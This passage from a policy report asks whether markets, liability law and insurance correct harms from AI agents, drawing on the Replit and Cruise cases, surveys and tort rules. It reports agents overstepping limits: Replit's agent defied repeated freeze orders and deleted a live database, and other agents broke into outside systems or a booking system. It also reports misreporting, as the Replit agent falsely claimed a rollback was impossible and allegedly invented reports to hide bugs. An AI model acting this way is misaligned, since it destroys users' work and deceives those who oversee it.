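Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. He was making an app on Replit by describing it to the platform's agent in ordinary language, a practice called vibe coding. According to the account on SaaStr, the deletion came after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. Lemkin had told the agent to freeze all changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

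The agent kept making changes anyway. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had not realised that Replit kept test and live data in a single database.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually. According to Fortune, he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The second explanation is plausible because the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Either way, a customer who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still there. NDTV reports that Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing data and reports to hide bugs.

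Most of these details come from Lemkin. The Stack points out that he did not publish the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" overstates the status of a project built quickly to test Replit's abilities. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted live data, calling this "unacceptable" and writing that it "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation.

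Within 72 hours, Replit announced that it would automatically separate test databases from live ones and keep the agent in the test version by default. It would also add one-click restoration, give the agent access to the documentation, and offer a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Lemkin welcomed these steps but noted that the planning mode would not truly enforce a freeze.

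Replit's revenue kept growing after the deletion. The table gives annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Figures for the period before the deletion come from SaaStr's *The $10M-$100M ARR Sprint*, and the September 2025 figure comes from SQ Magazine. Figures for the last two dates come from an outside estimate in *Replit passes $500M/year* (Asplund, 2026).

| Date | Annualised revenue | Approximate increase per month since the previous date |
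|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $10 million | |
| June 2025 | $100 million | $16 million |
| September 2025 | $150 million | $17 million |
| End of 2025 | $300 million | $41 million |
| April 2026 | $525 million | $56 million |

The deletion happened between the second and third dates, and revenue grew about as fast in dollars during that period as before it. In March 2026 investors valued the company at $9 billion, three times its valuation in the previous funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026). Data Phoenix reported more than 50 million users.

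Lemkin, too, kept using Replit. By late 2025 Lemkin had built more than ten apps with it, which people had used over 750,000 times, and had given a talk at the company. In a later SaaStr post, Lemkin praised the agent for remembering how these apps worked and how they handled user data. That memory makes Replit more useful to SaaStr, but it also makes switching to a competitor harder.

The case is an encouraging example of a company fixing a fault. Replit acted within days, without a court order or a new law, and separating the databases protects even customers who never heard of the accident. But software companies had kept test and live data apart for decades, so Replit could have done this before giving an agent access to either. The fix also didn't spread to the rest of the industry. Nine months later, the PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it deleted a live database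 on another company's servers.

There is much less evidence of punishment. Replit might have grown faster without the accident, and revenue from new customers can hide the loss of existing ones. The threat of losing customers may also have worked without anyone leaving. Masad's staff spent a weekend on the repairs, presumably because the company feared bad publicity. Still, if a refund and a quick repair are enough to keep customers, a seller may find it cheapest to release an agent early and add safeguards after the first accident that makes the news. Buyers would then get a safer product only after someone had been harmed.

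### What buyers do about unreliable agents

Many users have noticed that AI is unreliable. In December 2025, 80,508 users of Claude discussed their hopes and fears with an automated interviewer. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that users could name several concerns and 26.7% raised unreliability, more than any other; jobs and the economy came second at 22.3%. In a separate count, 37% said that unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and nearly four in five of those had experienced this themselves.

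The survey's respondents were talking about AI in general, not only agents. They were also active users of Claude, so the sample would miss people who had given up on it because of its errors. The survey still shows that a great many people find AI unreliable and keep using it.

Companies mostly respond by limiting what agents may do. In a survey reported by Fortune (2025), 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or noncore work. The research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 technology leaders at larger organisations and found that three quarters were trying out or using some kind of agent, but only 15% were even considering a fully autonomous one. These answers support the argument that organisations delay risky uses until a product has proved itself.

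Cancelled projects are weaker evidence, because companies cancel for many reasons. Gartner (2025) forecasts that firms will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Only the last of these has much to do with accidents. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reports that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because their goals were unclear. In a Gartner (2025) survey, 45% of marketing-technology leaders with agents in trial or use said that vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance, but an agent can do that without harming anyone.

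Sinch (2026), which sells communications services, reports from a survey of 2,527 managers at large companies that 74% of the companies had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing agent after a governance failure. According to CX Dive, nearly a third named exposed customer data as the leading cause, 22% named invented answers or risk to the brand, and 16% said they couldn't work out what had gone wrong. The last group could not have known whether a different supplier would have served them better.

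Companies with the most developed safeguards were more likely to have pulled agents back, and 81% had done so. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which detects failures that other companies miss. If that is right, some of the companies that reported no rollback had faulty agents and didn't know it. Companies with better safeguards might instead have more rollbacks because they use agents for riskier work.

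The rollbacks did not turn these buyers away from agents, since 98% of the companies were increasing their spending on AI communications. Sinch also reports that 86% had considered new communications providers, which are companies like Sinch that carry the messages. That figure doesn't show that anyone was replacing the supplier of a faulty agent.

Buyers may have become more cautious during 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys by the news site VentureBeat. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that let agents change live systems without human review, or were preparing to, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

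A real change of that size within a month would be remarkable, and differences between the samples may explain part of the apparent change. Each survey used a different group of volunteers, with 140 people in August. Reported use of OpenAI's tools for testing agents also rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which suggests that the two groups differed in more than their opinions. Another August result is more useful for judging whether buyers can compare products. Of the organisations that tested their AI systems before release, 61% had seen at least one system pass the tests and then fail in front of customers during the previous year.

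### Caution that misses the careless seller

When a buyer restricts all its agents, it lowers its exposure and the harm from any accident. But a careful seller then loses as much business as a careless one. Similarly, buyers in Akerlof's market who can't identify the good sellers offer everyone a low price. To reward reliability, buyers have to move their money from careless sellers to careful ones.

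There is little public evidence that customers detected and punished unreliable agents after the accidents of 2026. No published survey appears to have counted the customers who left Cursor or Railway after the PocketOS deletion, or OpenAI after its agents broke into other organisations' systems. Some may have left quietly. CrowdStrike's sales grew after its outage, even though that accident was far larger and easier to trace to one company.

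Buyers have little information for comparing the reliability of different sellers' agents. Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on shared public benchmarks, so buyers can compare how capable their models are. But each company designs its own tests of whether a model takes destructive or unauthorised actions, so buyers can't compare those results directly. These tests also cover the model alone, while customers buy it together with the seller's tools, permissions and backups. Replit's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and testing those models would not have revealed that Replit kept test and live data together.

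Companies that sell finished agents don't appear to publish failure rates for everyday work in a form that buyers can compare. Buyers can even have trouble telling whether a product is an agent. Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents did, while others had renamed chatbots and older automation software.

Sellers compete on qualities that customers can see. For example, Anthropic replaced permission prompts, which annoyed users every day, with an automated check. The change also seems to have reduced serious harm, so customers gained some safety that they could not have measured. Market pressure is likely to produce this kind of improvement whenever the safer design is also more convenient.

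### Waymo's safety record

Self-driving cars are the best example for anyone who thinks that reliable products win. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, built a reputation for caution and now has a strong safety record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

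| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag opened | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but outsiders can check them against federal crash reports. The method also went through peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the paper's main results were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes.

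Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population.

The comparison has limits, though none casts serious doubt on the finding that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's advantage is also smaller in rear-end collisions, where it has 48% fewer crashes with injuries. And 271 million miles is too few to measure deaths precisely, since there is only a little over one death per 100 million miles on American roads.

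Customers rewarded the company, whose paid rides grew from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 a week in April 2025, according to eWeek. But riders can't detect a rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles from their own trips. At that rate, someone who took ten five-mile trips a week would be in an injury crash about once every 570 years, so riders must judge safety mainly from news, published figures and how the ride feels.

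### What happened to Cruise

Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video that included the dragging, but Cruise said it had. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide on 26 October, and its chief executive resigned in November.

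The penalties that followed were mostly for what Cruise had left out of its reports. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies that operate self-driving cars to report crashes. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the federal road-safety regulator $1.5 million because its first reports on the collision did not mention the dragging. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. It had also reportedly settled with the injured woman for $8 million to $12 million.

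General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so commercial judgement eventually played a part. But by then Cruise had lost more than a year of driverless service, while Waymo kept expanding.

The injured woman was a pedestrian, not a customer, and California took Cruise's cars off the road before anyone could see whether riders would stop using them. The case therefore can't show that customers punish unsafe companies. It does show that a careless company can lose its market when a regulator can stop it from operating and punish it for hiding what happened.

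| Source of pressure | What it did to Cruise | What exists for software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | No visible exodus before the service stopped | Buyers can restrict agents, complain or switch |
| Operating permit | California suspended it 22 days after the collision | Most agents need no permit to operate |
| Mandatory accident reports | Federal authorities punished Cruise for leaving out the dragging | A few duties that cover only the gravest incidents |
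| Injury liability | A reported settlement of $8–12 million | Weaker for many accidents, because nobody is physically hurt and contracts often cap the seller's liability |

California requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition of these incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Neither the Replit deletion nor the PocketOS deletion would ordinarily qualify. Both became public because the affected customers chose to write about them.

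Mandatory reports also made Waymo's good record believable. The federal order covers even minor collisions, and the regulator can investigate a company whose reports look incomplete, so Waymo can't easily leave out its worst crashes. The order doesn't supply the number of miles driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate, but Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies can compare crash rates with those of human drivers only for operators that publish their mileage.

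For a software agent, the equivalent figures would be the number of serious errors and the number of consequential actions. The seller usually has the best records of the actions, but many of the errors are known only to the customers who suffered them. A large buyer could require the seller, by contract, to supply action logs and report every serious error it learns of. This would help that buyer notice failures and trace them to the agent. Other buyers would still have no figures to compare unless the seller published them or the first buyer was free to share them.

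## Checking whether liability and insurance return the cost

A large buyer can write protections into its contract with the seller. A stranger harmed by the agent has no contract but may be able to sue. Damages make a company that could have prevented the harm pay for part of it, which gives that company a reason to prevent the next accident.

Damages can have this effect without covering the whole loss. The debt-collection firm refused to pay $30 for a check because it bore only $20 of the $100 of harm that its wrong letters caused. If the people wrongly contacted recovered an eighth of their $80 loss, or $10, the firm's loss would rise to $30 and it would break even on the check.

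People who expect the market to correct AI agent accidents often assume that victims can sue. If companies protect strangers because they fear lawsuits, the correction depends on courts as well as customers, so it matters how often victims would win and how much they could collect. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to restrain AI companies.

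### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by the Learned Hand test, which takes its name from a judge:

**a company is negligent if: cost of the precaution < chance of harm × size of harm**

The debt-collection firm would fail this test if it skipped the check, because $30 is less than $100. If courts worked perfectly, it would buy the check under either rule.

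Both rules encourage care, but the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that only strict liability also restrains how much of a risky activity people do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains the distinction with driving, where care is how cautiously someone drives each mile and activity is how many miles they drive. Under negligence, a company that has taken every reasonable precaution doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when it decides how much to do.

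Suppose a firm's letters still cause strangers $40 of harm per thousand, even after reasonable checks. The firm starts with the debts easiest to collect, so each further batch of letters earns less.

| Batch of 1,000 letters | Firm's profit before damages | Harm to strangers | Sent under negligence? | Sent under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $40 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | $60 | $40 | Yes | Yes |
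| Third | $20 | $40 | Yes | No |

Under negligence, a careful firm would still send the third batch, even though it does more harm than the firm gains from it. In the yearly-harm formula, negligence can lower the failure rate and raise the catch rate, while strict liability can also limit exposure. This difference matters for agents because their exposure is growing fast.

Strict liability has drawbacks too. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, warns that early AI products may bring future benefits that neither the developer nor the user can charge for. If they have to pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit, they may abandon a useful product. Making the developer pay for everything could also encourage users to be careless. Herbosch argues that users should be responsible for risks they can understand, such as when a doctor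 knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on the tool anyway.

### When a company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year. A precaution that prevents the harm and costs $3 million a year would be worth taking, but the firm will refuse it because it would save the firm only $1 million a year.

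In general, such a firm takes a precaution only if

**cost < chance of harm × (the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller)**

The firm would pay for this precaution only if it had more than $3 billion in assets. Stricter liability wouldn't change its decision, because a court can't collect more than the firm has.

Compulsory insurance could give the firm a reason to take the precaution. If the law required cover for the full $10 billion, an insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year without the precaution and almost nothing with it. The firm would then spend $3 million to save about $10 million. The firm would not buy that much cover voluntarily, because it would be paying $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 million.

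Courts could also make companies pay more for smaller accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* mentions a proposal by Gabriel Weil to expand punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, so that a company pays for a catastrophe it narrowly avoided. Suppose the same carelessness also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a minor accident. Punitive damages of $200 million for that accident would add $2 million to the company's expected loss, raising it to $3 million, the cost of the precaution. The proposal depends on courts recognising a near miss and estimating how bad the catastrophe could have been.

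Whether a company is judgment-proof depends on its size relative to the harm. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and is paying it from its own funds. A company with that much money can also pay for a deleted database. But a start-up with $200,000 in the bank is judgment-proof against a $5 million loss, and many of the companies that build agents on other companies' models are small.

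### The law in December 2026

Congress has passed no general law on harm by AI agents, so American victims depend mainly on negligence and product liability. Product liability helps victims most when a flaw arises during production, such as a faulty sensor, because manufacturers are strictly liable for these manufacturing defects. But most AI errors come from training, and Herbosch explains that lawyers usually treat those as design defects. The victim then has to show that the developer could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to proving negligence. Herbosch would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect instead, though otherwise he thinks existing law needs adjustment rather than replacement.

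Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and people still disagree about what reasonable care requires. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. If Calo is right, American law may make each action safer but will do little to slow the growth in exposure.

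A new case may help define reasonable care. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its models' attacks on Hugging Face and other companies. The state accuses OpenAI of developing a dangerous product without adequate safeguards (Novak Jones, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*). The Los Angeles Times reports that the state also calls the attack foreseeable. Breaking into another company's systems is more serious than most agent accidents, but a ruling on which safeguards OpenAI owed to outsiders would matter for ordinary accidents too.

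The suit is weaker evidence that victims can protect themselves. The plaintiff is a state, with investigators and lawyers that few victims could afford. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) says that the attacks by several developers' agents, including OpenAI's, caused no reported damage. A private victim would therefore have had little to gain from suing.

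The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Sellers can't exclude this liability by contract.

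However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. Someone whose agent deletes their family photos could have a claim, but PocketOS could not because it is a company. A tenant could not claim either if their only loss was a flat that an agent wrongly refused them. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

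In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act addresses harm to strangers more directly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits the Medicare breach well. The draft has one Republican backer, and even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its liability rule targets developers, so a company that gives a sound model reckless permissions might still be liable only under ordinary negligence law.

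### Why many victims would recover little

Most victims would have trouble proving their case. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. To win damages, the person who was removed would have to find out what happened, identify the user, and prove that the user, the model's developer or the company that set up the agent was careless. Losing a place in a fitness class is too small a harm to justify that effort.

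For larger losses, courts can make proof easier. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That should help when an agent deletes the wrong database, which is an obvious error, but it helps less when an agent rejects a loan application, because the rejection might have been correct.

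Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice when nobody can tell whether better care would have prevented the harm. Under this "loss of chance" rule, the court multiplies the loss by the probability that carelessness caused it. If the loss were $10,000 and the probability 40%, the victim would receive $4,000. The usual standard requires a probability above 50%, so the same victim would receive nothing. The EU considered presuming that a company's proven fault had caused the harm, but dropped the proposal.

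Even a victim who can prove everything may be unable to recover damages for some kinds of loss. American courts generally don't award damages for pure economic loss, which occurs when carelessness costs a stranger money without injuring anyone or damaging the stranger's property. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller. The company that had chartered the ship lost the use of it for about two weeks, but the Supreme Court rejected its claim because the propeller belonged to the ship's owner.

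The rule prevents one mistake from leading to endless claims, but it excludes much of the harm that agents do. The car-rental firms that lost their bookings had a contract with PocketOS, but not with the companies behind the coding tool, the model or the cloud service. If they sued those companies for lost business, they would face this rule, although courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. Statutes sometimes cover harm that the rule excludes. American debt-collection law, for example, lets people claim up to $1,000 on top of any loss they can prove, unless the collector made an honest mistake despite reasonable procedures.

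Buyers have a contract with the seller, but it often limits what they can recover. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that Anthropic offers comparable terms. A company that pays $500 a month could recover at most $6,000, even if the agent destroyed a database worth $600,000. Developers protect business customers against some intellectual-property claims, but not against most other kinds of harm. Large customers accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers because only a few companies sell the best models.

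Liability caps are reasonable in that the buyer controls the agent's permissions and backups, and might neglect both if it expected full compensation. A cap also doesn't bind third parties, since they never agreed to it. But a developer that owes each customer at most a year's fees has less reason to prevent errors that cost customers far more.

The table shows how these obstacles could affect different victims.

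| Accident | Main obstacle in the United States | EU directive, if the product was defective |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's wrong dosage advice injures a patient | Proving that someone was careless | Covers the injury |
| An agent deletes its user's family photos | The seller's terms, and a loss too small to sue over | Covers the lost data |
| An agent deletes a company's live database | The cap in the contract | Doesn't cover companies |
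| A car-rental firm loses bookings held by its supplier | Pure economic loss, in a claim against the developer | Doesn't cover companies |
| An agent wrongly rejects a tenant | Discovering and proving the error | Doesn't cover purely financial loss |

### What insurers can add

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careful clients less, inspect clients' systems, make them bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover those without basic safeguards. It also sees claims from many companies, so it can detect patterns that no single client could. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and car insurers have funded crash-test research since 1959. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that premiums tied to safety standards could work the same way for AI developers.

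Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because clients who don't pay for their own losses have less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a court would make the debt-collection firm pay strangers their full $80. Without insurance, the firm buys the $30 address check to avoid a $100 loss. If an insurer covers the $80 and charges the same premium whether or not the firm checks addresses, the check again saves the firm only $20, so the firm drops it. A premium discount of more than $10 would make the check worth buying. The insurer could afford the discount because the check saves it $80, but it has to know whether the firm really runs the check.

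Insurers often know little about how their clients use AI. The organisers of a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, quoted by CSIS, said this was why most answers rested on opinion instead of data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

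Insurance is also hard to price when losses vary so much. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that a mistaken chatbot cost Air Canada with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The cases have little in common except AI, but a broad policy might have to cover either. An insurer would normally start with limited cover and expand it as claims came in. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that this won't work for agents, because they change faster than claims accumulate, and recommends using performance tests to help set premiums. That would reward reliable agents directly, if the tests predict accidents in everyday use.

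Correlated failures are even harder to insure. An insurer with 10,000 clients, each insured for $1 million and each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a full claim in a year, expects to pay $10 million a year. If one faulty model causes every client to claim at once, the insurer owes $10 billion. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so insurers have good reason to worry about many clients claiming at once.

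### The case for compulsory insurance

According to Trout, insurers can prevent more harm than moral hazard causes only if companies would otherwise take too little care, for example because they are judgment-proof, racing competitors or overconfident. Trout finds much less room for improvement with small risks and accidents that hurt a product's own customers, because market pressure already adds to the threat of lawsuits. Insurers could help most with catastrophes that hurt third parties.

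The paper applies this to the companies that develop the most advanced models. It finds that they compete fiercely for market share and underinvest in safety research, partly because their rivals would share the benefits. A single disaster could also ruin the industry's reputation, but the company that took the risk would bear only part of that damage. Trout recommends requiring these few developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together, so that they couldn't switch to a competitor with laxer inspections.

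Trout would also forbid developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives. CSIS points out that a captive only sets aside some of the company's own money, so no outsider has money at stake and therefore a reason to inspect.

Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from wider demand for such cover but did not fund the research. The paper is mostly theoretical, and Trout concedes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business or encouraged clients to hide information. Still, its main conclusion counts against relying on markets alone, because Trout doesn't expect the right kind of insurer to appear unless governments require the cover.

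Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Under a 1957 American law, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, and the industry jointly covers about $13 billion more. The government guarantees the rest. Plant operators also jointly own an insurer, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits with helping the industry regulate itself. The comparison fits a few large AI developers better than it fits the thousands of companies that use agents. CSIS notes that the nuclear law covers only about a hundred reactors in known locations under one regulator.

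### How insurers behaved in 2026

In 2026, many insurers secured the right to exclude AI from their coverage entirely. On 1 January, a standard exclusion for generative AI became available for general liability policies, which cover harm to outsiders. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites April reporting that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One exclusion, from the insurer W.R. Berkley, applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a victim's claim that AI was involved could be enough to give the insurer a reason not to pay.

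Insurers don't always use the exclusions they get approved. AIG, for instance, says it has no current plans to apply its own. Claims Journal found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. Some, however, were discussing exclusions for faults that hit many clients at once, and for costly decisions by an agent that worked as designed. The second exclusion would remove cover for many of the accidents relevant to this report.

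New policies for AI are appearing, but their coverage limits are low. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, which is close to the ideal of an insurer that inspects before it sells. According to CSIS, a client can buy at most $25 million to $50 million of cover from such specialist products. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, far less than the $10 billion accident in the judgment-proof example.

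Most cover for agents still comes from older policies that don't mention AI. This "silent cover" has the same fault as the flat premium in the debt-collection example, since a client can put an agent in charge of refunds without paying more. It could also leave claims contested across several kinds of policy, according to a warning reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

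*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with the PocketOS deletion, which shows how such a dispute could arise. Cyber policies usually pay after a security event, such as unauthorised access. The PocketOS agent used a valid token, and no conventional attacker was behind it. An insurer could argue that no security event took place, while the client could reply that nobody had authorised the agent to use that token.

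Even insurers have trouble saying which policy should cover an AI loss. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that sets out four kinds of AI loss, including a defective output that harms a third party. The two companies say that each kind involves different policies, but they don't name the policies.

A client can also lose cover because of its own answers to an insurer. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains that statements about AI governance in an application can become warranties, which an insurer may later use to deny a claim. If a company writes that a person reviews every payment, but its staff approve payments without looking, it could discover after an accident that it has no cover. That gives companies a reason to carry out the safeguards they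 describe, although some will respond by describing them more vaguely.

Exclusions affect the incentives of large and small companies in opposite ways. A large company without cover has to pay for its agent's accidents itself, so it will probably take more care or give the agent less to do. CSIS expects the lack of cover to slow adoption, which would limit exposure. A small company without cover may go bankrupt after a serious accident. If a $1 million accident is enough to bankrupt it, it has no more to lose from a $50 million one. Its victims also lose the insurer that might have paid them.

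### How little loss history exists

Insurers can't yet learn much about companies that use agents from past claims. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deepfakes and copyright disputes stood out, while companies that deploy AI "barely register". Deepfakes are a form of misuse, and copyright suits mostly concern how developers train their models, so neither helps an insurer price coverage for an agent that handles refunds.

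The number of lawsuits over generative AI is growing quickly. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites a count by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re of more than 700 American suits by the end of 2025, up 978% since 2021. That implies only about 65 suits by 2021, so the percentage is high partly because the count started low. An insurer also couldn't use more suits about copyright or chatbots to estimate how often agents delete databases.

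Companies that use agents might be missing from these records because they have few accidents, or because their accidents seldom reach court. Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared a database of AI incidents with the opinions of American federal courts. Safety failures and limitations of AI systems made up 261 of the incidents, or 26%, but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. The comparison leaves out state courts, where Americans bring most injury claims, and cases that settled before a judge wrote an opinion. The incidents Kumar and colleagues catalogued also show that such accidents cause harm.

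Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* that confirmed AI claims understate insurers' exposure because AI losses also fall under cyber, liability and directors' policies. If an agent sends customer records to the wrong person, for example, the insurer may record the claim as an ordinary data breach.

Liability can discourage companies from keeping better records. An article on the AI Incident Database website points out that companies are often best placed to document their AI failures, but that such a record also lists harms they could be sued for. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives companies a reason to prevent accidents but also a reason not to record them, which protected reporting could weaken. CSIS proposes a national incident database modelled on the American aviation system, in which pilots and others report safety problems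 in confidence.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the best public attempt to measure risk per use, supports self-correction. It combined several measures of AI incidents into one index and several measures of use into another. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the use index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions of the calculation that left out one or two data sources.

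But the incident index includes copyright suits, banned accounts and reports of child abuse material, so much of it measures misuse or legal disputes. The use index covers chatbots as well as agents. This evidence is too weak to justify an insurer cutting its premiums for refund agents by 80%.

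## Deciding what to rely on for a given agent

A company that wants to use an agent now and a lawmaker deciding whether a statute should cover it can't wait for better loss records, as an insurer can before pricing coverage. They can put rough values into the harm formula from the first section and see which ones matter.

### Three agents compared

The table applies the formula to three invented agents. The coding assistant works for one software company in a test environment, with copies of the data and no keys to live systems. The refund agent decides claims for a retailer whose trained staff check every decision. It errs by refusing refunds that the retailer owed. The personal agent shops, makes bookings and fills in forms on other people's websites for about 27,000 users, and takes one consequential action a day for each user.

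Every starting value and yearly change is an assumption. The arrows run from now to two years from now.

| | Coding assistant | Refund agent | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, actions a year | 500,000 → 2 million (doubles yearly) | 100,000 → 150,000 (25,000 more each year) | 10 million → 90 million (triples yearly) |
| p, failure rate (halves every eight months) | 1% → 0.125% | 0.5% → 0.0625% | 0.1% → 0.0125% |
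| c, catch rate | 50% → 50% | 90% → 60% (15 points lower each year) | 20% → 20% |
| L, average loss | $20 → $20 | $200 → $200 | $100 → $150 ($25 more each year) |
| **Yearly harm** | **$50,000 → $25,000** | **$10,000 → $7,500** | **$800,000 → $1.35 million** |
| Harm per action | 10 cents → 1.25 cents | 10 cents → 5 cents | 8 cents → 1.5 cents |
| Who bears most of it | The company itself | Customers refused a refund | Users, shops and strangers |
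| Deciding factor | p | c | N |

Eight months is near the middle of the earlier estimate that failures halve every four to 14 months. Tripling N each year is cautious for a personal agent, since orders placed by agents in Forter's network rose 197-fold in one year, though from a tiny base. The personal agent's average loss of $100 per uncaught error consists of $40 from ordinary errors and $60 from the one in 10,000 that costs $600,000, such as sending the money for a house to the wrong account.

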